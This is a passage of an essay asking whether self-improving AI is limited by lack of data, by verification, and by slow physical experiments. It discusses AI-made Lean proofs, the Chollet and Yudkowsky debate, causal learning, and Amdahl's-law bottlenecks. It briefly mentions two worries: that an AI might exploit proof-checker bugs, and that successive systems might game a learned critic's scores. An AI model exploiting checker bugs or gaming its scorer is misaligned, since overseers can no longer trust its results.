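Selecting which generated data to train on can do more. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) trained models on generated examples that a verifier had filtered, and found that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse. The filter adds information about which outputs were good, which the generating model did not have in usable form. Shumailov's models had no such filter, whereas AlphaZero had the rules of chess to determine who won each game, so model collapse is poor evidence that systems like AlphaZero must decline.

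### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is the best place to look for results more impressive than those in board games. A theorem follows from its axioms whatever the world is like, so proving it requires no experiment. Proofs can also be checked reliably, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

Schaul illustrated his conditions with an imaginary closed system in which an agent has Lean, a collection of conjectures and a growing stock of lemmas (small results that help to prove larger ones). The agent gets a point for every new proof that Lean accepts. It learns to break problems into reusable parts and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

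Two years later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The system that found it was far from closed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reports that the work took months of repeated guidance from an expert and that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt each.

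On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about how hard it is to calculate certain quantities. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, there is a fast way to calculate the determinant but no known fast way to calculate the permanent. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that there is none. Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, by Anthropic's proof, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of an n × n matrix must grow at least as fast as e^(C·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant C. This eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

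Both proofs first compress the problem in a highly non-trivial way and then use diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Two researchers' comments count against the sceptical view that the models only combined tricks they had read about. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur, whom the Chinese reporter 张 (2026) quotes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, said the result went far beyond the techniques that mathematicians had before. In Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz discusses one of OpenAI's October proofs, on a conjecture that she had worked on for much of her career. She describes its central device, a way of encoding information, as "completely new" and "bizarre".

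The invariant subspace problem is the clearest example of what computation can add without new data. A rotation of ordinary space leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace, a part of the space that the operation maps into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (one where lengths and angles are still defined) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has none.

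*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Claude found the proof on 14 November. While working on it, on 5 November, Claude had read a construction from a result that OpenAI published in October. OpenAI's operator had no hyperinvariant subspaces, which are subspaces that every operator commuting with it maps into themselves. That was an easier target, because an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have ordinary invariant ones. OpenAI kept the blocks of its operator separate, whereas Claude joined copies of the same block by small perturbations.

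So Claude did receive new data during the search, but the data were mathematical, and producing them required no measurements. If the two companies' systems had shared one sealed computer, the construction would have been available inside it. The models depended more on the human mathematics they had learned before they started, including definitions, techniques and a sense of which problems matter. A machine sealed off from new data could keep this knowledge, but one developed inside Chalmers's sealed virtual world would have to start without most of it.

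It is less clear whether a machine could do without inherited human mathematics. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Gabriel Poesia and colleagues gave an agent only the axioms of logic, arithmetic or group theory and had it invent conjectures and try to prove them. It learned to prove harder ones over time, but they were still elementary, and nobody has shown that a system can get from bare axioms to research mathematics by itself. AlphaZero did the equivalent in chess, where the goal is fixed. A mathematician also has to decide which of infinitely many true statements are worth proving.

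### What a verifier can and cannot check

AlphaZero, the programming model and the provers all had a reliable verifier inside the system. A verifier is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as in sudoku. The P ≠ NP conjecture, a relative of VP ≠ VNP, is a precise version of this idea. It states that computers can quickly check answers to some problems that they cannot quickly solve. Aaronson puts the chance that it is true at 96%. If it is false and someone finds a practical method, a closed system with a verifier would be even better off, because it could find many answers about as easily as it checks them.

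The history of the invariant subspace problem illustrates the risk of working without a verifier. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap was found a few days later. In 2023 Per Enflo, a leading expert on the problem, posted another claimed proof of the same answer. A machine that rewarded itself for arguments that convinced experts might have accepted either proof and built on it for years.

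In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. But a proof checker is a program and can have bugs, and earlier bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1. AI models became good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He responded to the worry by building a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted Alpöge's proof, and that some of them were written independently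 in different programming languages.

A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Checking the statement was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted it in Lean's mathematical library. For the invariant subspace problem, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every term of the formal statement back to its definition. The auditors also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, a change that makes the claim false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. Torres describes a worse case, where researchers found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not match the written proof. A machine in a closed system could misstate its own theorems and still be rewarded for proving them.

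Outside games, code and proofs, verifiers are harder to come by:

| Question | What could check the answer | Available without new data? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this line of play win at chess? | The rules | Yes |
| Does this program return the right output for a given input? | Running it | Yes, if the right output is known |
| Does this proof establish the theorem? | A proof checker | Yes |
| Is this theorem worth proving? | Mathematicians' judgement | Only an imitation of it |
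| Is this novel any good? | Readers | Only an imitation of them |
| Is this AI more intelligent than the last one? | A broad set of tests | In part |
| Does this drug lower blood pressure? | A trial with patients | No |

The most important question for an intelligence explosion is whether a closed system can build better AI. Given enough computing power, it can train a successor and test it on programming and mathematics. But if it has only those tests, it will select for skill in those subjects, which need not make successors better at judging evidence or choosing research problems. Adding a learned critic to assess other abilities brings back the problem with feedback, because each generation might get better at raising the critic's scores without improving at those abilities.

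Schaul proposes replacing the single critic with many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, and judging afterwards whether playing a game made the agent better overall. A fair score is easier to write for a debate or a negotiation than for intelligence in general, and it is easier to notice a game's bad effects than to design a game that can't have any. But something still has to decide what counts as better overall, and in a closed system that decision can't draw on outside feedback either.

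A machine that receives no new data could generate many mechanisms by which a drug might lower blood pressure and work out the consequences of each without error. But if its original data fit more than one of them, no verifier inside the machine could determine which is true.

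## How much observation and intervention a strong reasoner needs

That machine would need evidence from outside, such as the results of a drug trial. If every advance required a long run of observations, the machine could improve only as fast as they came in. The need for evidence would hardly slow an intelligence explosion if a strong reasoner could manage with very little. The AI researcher François Chollet has given the best-known argument that contact with the world is the limit on such improvement, and Yudkowsky has argued for years that it is not.

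### Chollet's essay and two replies

Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) is an essay against the idea that a "seed AI", slightly above the human level, could set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage, quoting it at length, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

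Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialised for a situation and that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns, while our world has many. Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads M times and tails N times. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads and no tails it gives 5/6. This rule can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always gives 73% is right only for a coin with that bias. People are more general still, because they would notice if heads and tails simply alternated, while Laplace's rule would stay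 near 50%. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a machine could have more of it than people do without contradicting the theorem Chollet cited.

Chollet's next premise was that a "brain in jar" gains nothing from being improved on its own, just as a factory produces no more if only the conveyor belt speeds up. He wrote that children who grow up without human company never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky denied that he, Bostrom or any other major technical writer on the subject had ever proposed a mind independent of its situation. He argued that children reliably had company throughout human evolution, so there was no selection for brains that develop without it, but an engineer might have reason to build one. His most relevant reply here was that a mind needs some experience to get from general ability to a particular skill, but may not need much. He asked why it would matter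 if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. Chollet's essay doesn't estimate how much experience is needed, and without an estimate his premise cannot rule out an explosion.

Chollet also argued that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". His reasons were that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that a potential genius born 10,000 years ago would have had little to work with. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same size and speed, so differences among people are weak evidence about machines. By Chollet's reasoning, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would show that humans could not reach the Moon. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose minds ran 1,000 times faster, with computers but no new physics or biology experiments, and guessed that AI might progress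 50 times faster. That guess partly supports Chollet's point, since something other than brains would limit progress, but a decade of progress would still take only about ten weeks.

Finally, Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, in books, tools and other people. He concluded that no single AI could build an AI greater than itself, just as no individual human could. In reply, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, which in three days surpassed everything human players had learned about Go. He also cited Garry Kasparov's chess win over thousands of people who chose their moves together online, which suggests that brains connected only by speech combine poorly. Neither example involves the outside evidence that science needs. A simpler answer is that an AI can read civilisation's books and run as a million copies, which might amount to a civilisation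 of its own.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, similarly argued that a simulated population of average humans would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains how individuals changed history. But he disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a linear pace even though it constantly improves its own tools. Barak thought those tools were making science accelerate, as when quantum physics helps people build computers and computers then simulate physics. Yudkowsky, by contrast, broadly accepted Chollet's description of recent science and blamed the linear pace on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single AI.

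### What Chollet has argued since

Chollet maintained his main argument in a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. He said that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together, and is not a property of the brain alone in the way that height is a property of a building. He argued that improving one part only exposes a new bottleneck elsewhere. In his view, Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a great problem at the right time, and without that problem he might have remained a patent clerk with "potential intelligence".

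His view of general intelligence seems to have softened, though. *On the measure of intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" in both people and machines. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule. ARC therefore tests the ability to learn a lot from very little data, which Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have in abundance.

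OpenAI's o3 model achieved a high score on ARC in December 2024. The next month, Chollet commented that a pass "says rather little about how intelligent your system is". In May 2024 he had said that using language models to produce 100 times more low-quality papers would slow science down. The programmer Simon Willison quotes both remarks on his blog. The remark about papers is the bottleneck argument again, because a lack of low-quality papers was not limiting science. That argument does not apply to the machine-checked proofs of 2026, which settled questions that mathematicians had wanted answered for decades.

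### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky had set out his own view in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. After a month and a half, the 4,194,304 bits received form a grid. Years of work leave two main theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or that it is a state of a cellular automaton. A second grid arrives ten years after the first and fits only the picture theory, and a third lets physicists correct their equations of motion. The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings running our universe as a simulation. For them, only three days pass between their first message and humanity's escape into their world.

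Yudkowsky concluded from this story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The people in the story need so little data because they spend ten years thinking about each grid and already have all of human mathematics.

A simple calculation supports the view that a strong reasoner needs little observation. Each answer to a yes-or-no question should eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so choosing among N equally likely hypotheses takes at least log₂ N bits. For about a million hypotheses, this is only 20 bits. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7 million bits, while the equations of general relativity might fit into 8,000. If the picture's bits were all independent and relevant, one picture would be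 far more than enough to identify the equations.

But log₂ N is a minimum, and real observations can be much less informative. If a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, each toss gives about 0.001 bits of evidence on average about which it is, and it takes roughly 17,000 tosses to reach odds of a million to one. If two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations, no number of observations can distinguish them.

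A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that an AI watching a video of falling apples would soon run out of new things to learn. The second and third frames reveal a lot, including that there are objects and that they accelerate, but by the twentieth frame there is little left to learn. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. To believe in Newton's law, the AI would have to assume an enormous unseen planet. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. In the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to shield a delicate balance from draughts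 to measure the attraction between lead balls. Astronomers later needed precise records of Mercury's orbit to find that Newton's theory was slightly wrong.

Titotal also revealed that the two sample images in the post, of an apple and a field of grass, were computer graphics whose code contained no law of gravity. This matters for a sealed virtual world, because its inhabitants can observe only the physics its programmers put in. A narrow form of Yudkowsky's claim is still plausible. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed cabin could not tell gravity from steady acceleration, so a superintelligence that considered the same situation might soon think of general relativity. But the apple would give it no reason to prefer the theory to simpler ones. Titotal grants that no real AI would be so short of data.

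### The cost of the search

The 20-bit calculation also leaves out the computing. A reasoner that tests N hypotheses one at a time needs data in proportion to log₂ N but computing in proportion to N. Twenty bits of data can single out one of a million hypotheses, and a computer can test them all. If the right hypothesis is a 1,000-bit program, 1,000 bits of ideal data could identify it, but there are about 10^301 programs of that length to test.

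Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses Solomonoff induction, which, like AIXI, gives simpler hypotheses more weight. *That Alien Message* uses this method to describe a theoretical limit and assumes infinite computing power. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky called the method "utterly intractable". So his argument shows that lack of data need not stop a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which no real machine will have.

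People avoid the exhaustive search by building new hypotheses from ideas they already have, as Einstein did with Riemann's geometry. A better mind could presumably do this better, but nobody knows by how much. In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, Yudkowsky agreed with a critic that an early program for finding physical laws did not support his own claim. He called such work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". The program's makers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a setting where doing so was useful.

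### Watching and intervening

Another small calculation supports Chollet's view. Suppose a program has records of many machines, of which 40% run hot and vibrate, 40% do neither, 10% only run hot and 10% only vibrate. Heat may cause the vibration, vibration may cause the heat, or a worn part may cause both. All three explanations can fit these figures perfectly. A trillion more records would provide no evidence for one over another, so even Solomonoff induction would keep whatever preference it started with.

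An engineer can settle the matter by heating some machines and shaking others:

| Explanation | Both hot and vibrating, in the records | Vibrates when someone heats it | Runs hot when someone shakes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat causes vibration | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Vibration causes heat | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Wear causes both | 40% | 50% | 50% |

If 16 out of 20 machines vibrate when heated in a trial, the odds shift by a factor of 47 in favour of heat as the cause. Observational records could not produce that shift, even if there were a trillion of them.

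Passive data are sometimes more helpful than this. The records may show that the heat came first. A third variable can also help. If heavy loads and cold weather are unrelated to each other but both are associated with breakdowns, the likeliest explanation is that both cause breakdowns, provided there are no hidden causes. Settling the rest may take only a few interventions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) cites a proof that n − 1 interventions are always enough, and sometimes necessary, to determine the causal structure of n variables. Ten variables have about 4 × 10^18 possible causal structures without loops, and nine experiments can identify the right one if each has enough trials and there are no hidden causes.

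The reasoner also doesn't have to intervene itself. An AI that reads a report of the heating experiment learns as much about the cause as the engineer did. Language models have read about an enormous number of experiments, so the limit applies to them only where nobody has yet done the right experiment.

### What an agent has to know

This limit matters because, in an important class of cases, a machine cannot do well without knowing what causes what. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. In general, an agent that makes nearly the best possible decisions after every such change must have learned an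 approximate causal model, which one could reconstruct from its decisions. If the agent's training data fit two causal directions equally well, it can only guess between them, however intelligent it is.

The theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable and its decisions do not affect the environment. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove the second restriction.

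Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do change their surroundings. Suppose that an agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Its behaviour then contains an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads to a given result, with an error of at most:

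√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If n is 101, δ is 0.1 and P is one half, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the truth. The bound tightens as the goals get longer, so an agent that can carry out long plans must know its environment accurately. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Neither theorem requires the agent to have run the experiments itself.

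### What AI systems learn by watching and by acting

Newton's law of gravity is a good test of passive learning, because Newton relied heavily on observations of planets that nobody could move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the force on a planet. Its force predictions followed a nonsensical law that differed for each sample of solar systems.

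In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The original model had treated each position as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it could see a long record of past positions, and learned to represent Newtonian forces when it could see only the most recent ones. It still had only passive data about orbits, so a system can fail to find a law because it starts with the wrong assumptions, even when its data are sufficient. This supports Yudkowsky's view that better reasoners need less data, although here people chose the assumptions and already knew the answer.

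A system can also learn to experiment by watching others do it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent to imitate an expert that changed each of five variables in turn, observed the effects and then used what it found to maximise one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in the training examples, but when the agent was tested in worlds where D was the main influence on E, it discovered this by experimenting and earned close to the highest possible reward. It still had to intervene during the test, because observing the new world was not enough.

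*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models as experimenters. They had to work out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether it needed all of those objects together or any one of them. There were 32 possible explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty, and each test gave at most 1 bit. When the machine needed all the right objects together, 69% of the people who chose their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. The watchers saw the same tests and results, so an ideal reasoner would have done equally well in either role. Choosing the tests probably helped people because they were testing the ideas they had in mind, since it gave them no extra information. In this harder version, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, while 34 of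 51 people did so.

Models were much worse at a task with noisy numbers. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 15 and 50 observations of four to seven variables and a small budget of interventions, and asked them to draw an arrow from each cause to its effect. The score combines how many of the drawn arrows were right with how many of the true ones the model found:

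| Method | Observation only | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, a standard algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Random guessing scored 23.6%. Interventions tripled the algorithm's score, so they were informative, but neither model benefited from them. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they could analyze the data only by reading the numbers or using a few statistical tools. A model that could write and run its own programs could have used PC. The benchmark also returned the result of every intervention immediately, which few experiments outside a computer do.

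## Experiments in the physical world as a limit on speed

Outside a computer, an experiment takes as long as the process it studies. A mouse's pregnancy lasts about three weeks, and a researcher's ideas cannot shorten it. Heylighen argued that a mind cut off from the world could not become intelligent. A milder objection accepts that a machine may be brilliant but holds that it must still wait for experimental results. This objection is older than Heylighen's paper, and it has become the more common of the two now that language models do so much without bodies.

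### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made this objection in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium. He thought a machine smarter than people might well appear by 2045, but that "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which such an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power, works out within hours how proteins fold, and orders custom proteins by email. Two days later it has a tiny device that can build more advanced ones.

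Kelly called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argued that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers do not contain enough data. Getting more data requires experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

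He had no doubt that AI would speed up science, so the dispute is about how much. In a later essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) considered whether simulations could replace slow experiments. He argued that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that people have to test it against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. That is true, but it matters more in some sciences than in others. Astronomers can calculate a thousand years of planetary motion in seconds because they established long ago that they can safely ignore nearly everything about a planet except its mass, position and velocity, but biologists do not yet know what they can safely ignore about a cell.

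Kelly mainly argued against the belief that a superintelligence would quickly solve the world's problems. Even if he was right, machines might design better machines for years while cancer research still had to wait for experiments on mice. His argument counts against an intelligence explosion only if designing better machines also depends on slow experiments.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepted much of Kelly's point and still forecast very fast progress. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. He imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body but could order materials and direct laboratory equipment. He then asked how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, since an air force that is short of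 planes gains nothing from more pilots. He listed five things that could hold such an AI back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own rate, and many experiments have to build on the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only three days.
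- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and fears slow down even technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Amodei expected these limits to be tight at first and all but the physical laws to loosen later, because an intelligent system can look for ways around them. It might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or speed up the construction of a bigger collider.

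His forecast for biology rests on a guess that more than half of progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thought that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because many past discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He therefore predicted 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of such an AI's arrival, including the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan.

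Amodei was also open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average rate in the first case is at least as high. This is because he assumed a fixed delay while researchers run experiments, learn from their mistakes and try again. One year is too short for that, but over ten years many projects could go through the delay in parallel.

Amodei's CRISPR example is a good one, but it shows only that some discoveries were delayed for lack of a clever idea. He does not estimate how many others could not be made until someone took a measurement.

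Amodei still held this view in early 2026, when he said in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that clinical trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". He worried that AI would discover drugs faster than regulators could deal with them. One commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thought he had conceded too much to the sceptics, and could not see how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

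### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that a research project takes ten years, of which 60% is thinking and 40% is unavoidable waiting. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster reduces six years of thinking to about two days. The four years of waiting remain, so the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster. In general, if waiting takes up a share w of the time and thinking becomes k times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of:

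1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large k gets, the factor never exceeds 1/w. Thinking ten times faster makes this project 2.2 times faster, and a further hundredfold increase in thinking speed adds very little. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) gives a more pessimistic example. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

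By the same formula, a tenfold acceleration like the one Amodei predicts is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time that research takes now. But the formula assumes that researchers carry out the same experiments in the same order, and a better researcher might not. Suppose that the four years of waiting consist of eight clinical experiments, one after another. Each takes five months to recruit patients and one month to treat them. If thinking is 1,000 times faster, the results are:

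| Change to the experiments | Waiting that remains | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 2.5 times |
| Better choices make half of them unnecessary | 2 years | 5 times |
| Each needs a fifth as many patients, so recruitment takes one month | 16 months | 7.5 times |
| They run in two rounds of four at once | 1 year | 10 times |
| Simulation replaces six of the eight | 1 year | 10 times |
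| They run in two rounds of four at once, with a fifth as many patients in each | 4 months | 29 times |

How small an experiment can be depends on what it is meant to detect. A typical trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the drug's effect relative to the natural variation among patients. That is about 400 patients per group if d is 0.2, but only 25 if d is 0.8. This supports Amodei's claim that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. But a stronger drug would not shorten a month-long course of treatment, and a small trial can miss a rare side effect.

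Running experiments in parallel costs more money and materials, and it works only when no experiment depends on the result of another. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody has to develop the simulator first. Trammell argues that only so many researchers can usefully work in parallel at any given time, and that better tools for dividing up and recombining their work raise that limit.

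The figure of 2.5 is correct for a fixed plan, and sceptics are right that extra thinking speed soon stops helping in that case. But the table also shows that the result depends heavily on which plan is used.

### A delay in every generation

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, applies similar arithmetic to self-improving machines. He writes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. (This assumes that each component takes the same time.) Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, and he thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

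"Slow" would be more accurate than "halt", because the tenfold ceiling applies to one algorithm and a successor might not need the slow component. But a delay that recurs in every generation changes the growth curve. Yudkowsky's halving series fits infinitely many doublings of speed into four years. If each doubling also requires three months to manufacture new chips, the first 40 take about 14 years. Growth then settles to one doubling every three months, which is still sixteenfold a year. If each doubling needs a new factory that takes two years to build, speed doubles only about every two years, roughly the historical pace of computer chips.

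The length of the delay matters just as much for intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. A one-month delay per generation adds about four years in total, well within the decades that Chalmers allows between AI+ and AI++, while a two-year delay adds 98 years. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong if every generation needs new factories and weak if most improvements are in software, which can run on existing machines.

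### Weak links

Economists have a more general version of the same idea. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what the computer should calculate. Jones calls tasks like this weak links because they limit overall productivity.

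How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. The formula is simplest when σ is one half. If tasks account for shares s₁, s₂ and so on of the economy, and people or machines become x₁, x₂ and so on times as productive at them, output rises by a factor of:

1 / (s₁/x₁ + s₂/x₂ + …)

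This formula describes the ten-year project when the two tasks are thinking and waiting. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so an infinite supply of it would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%.

The same formula implies that the gains arrive late. With a tenth of the economy still unautomated, unlimited machine productivity everywhere else can raise output at most tenfold. With a hundredth left, the limit is a hundredfold, and with nothing left, this limit disappears. Jones therefore thinks it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate if machines can do everything people do. In the working-paper version of his article, he adds that this requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

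Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of this kind to American data and found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of their Princeton talk, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from their paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable only after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, however, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, thinks automation will come sooner and expects growth of at least 30% a year by then. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be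 able to do the remaining tasks.

All these forecasts are about the economy, which can grow slowly while machines become much more intelligent. Full automation also would not remove every delay in a laboratory. A robot can replace the technician who moves samples between instruments, but the cells in the samples still need a week to grow.

### Drugs, laboratories and simulations

The delays are easiest to see in drug development. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A faster designer could have saved at most those two days. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, but that would have required a different approval process rather than a better vaccine design.

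Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one of the most advanced drugs that AI has helped to design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. Human testing began in late 2021, and the first results on whether the drug worked came three years later. In that trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The results are promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the company still had to run larger trials. Apart from the 12 weeks of treatment, most of the three years was spent on other steps, such as safety tests, approvals and recruitment.

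In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) explains why better drugs need not mean faster trials. About 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If AI raised the success rate to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, but each trial could take as long as before. Teslo also criticises the idea that trials might take only one year. She attributes this idea to Amodei, but Patel supposed it in their interview.

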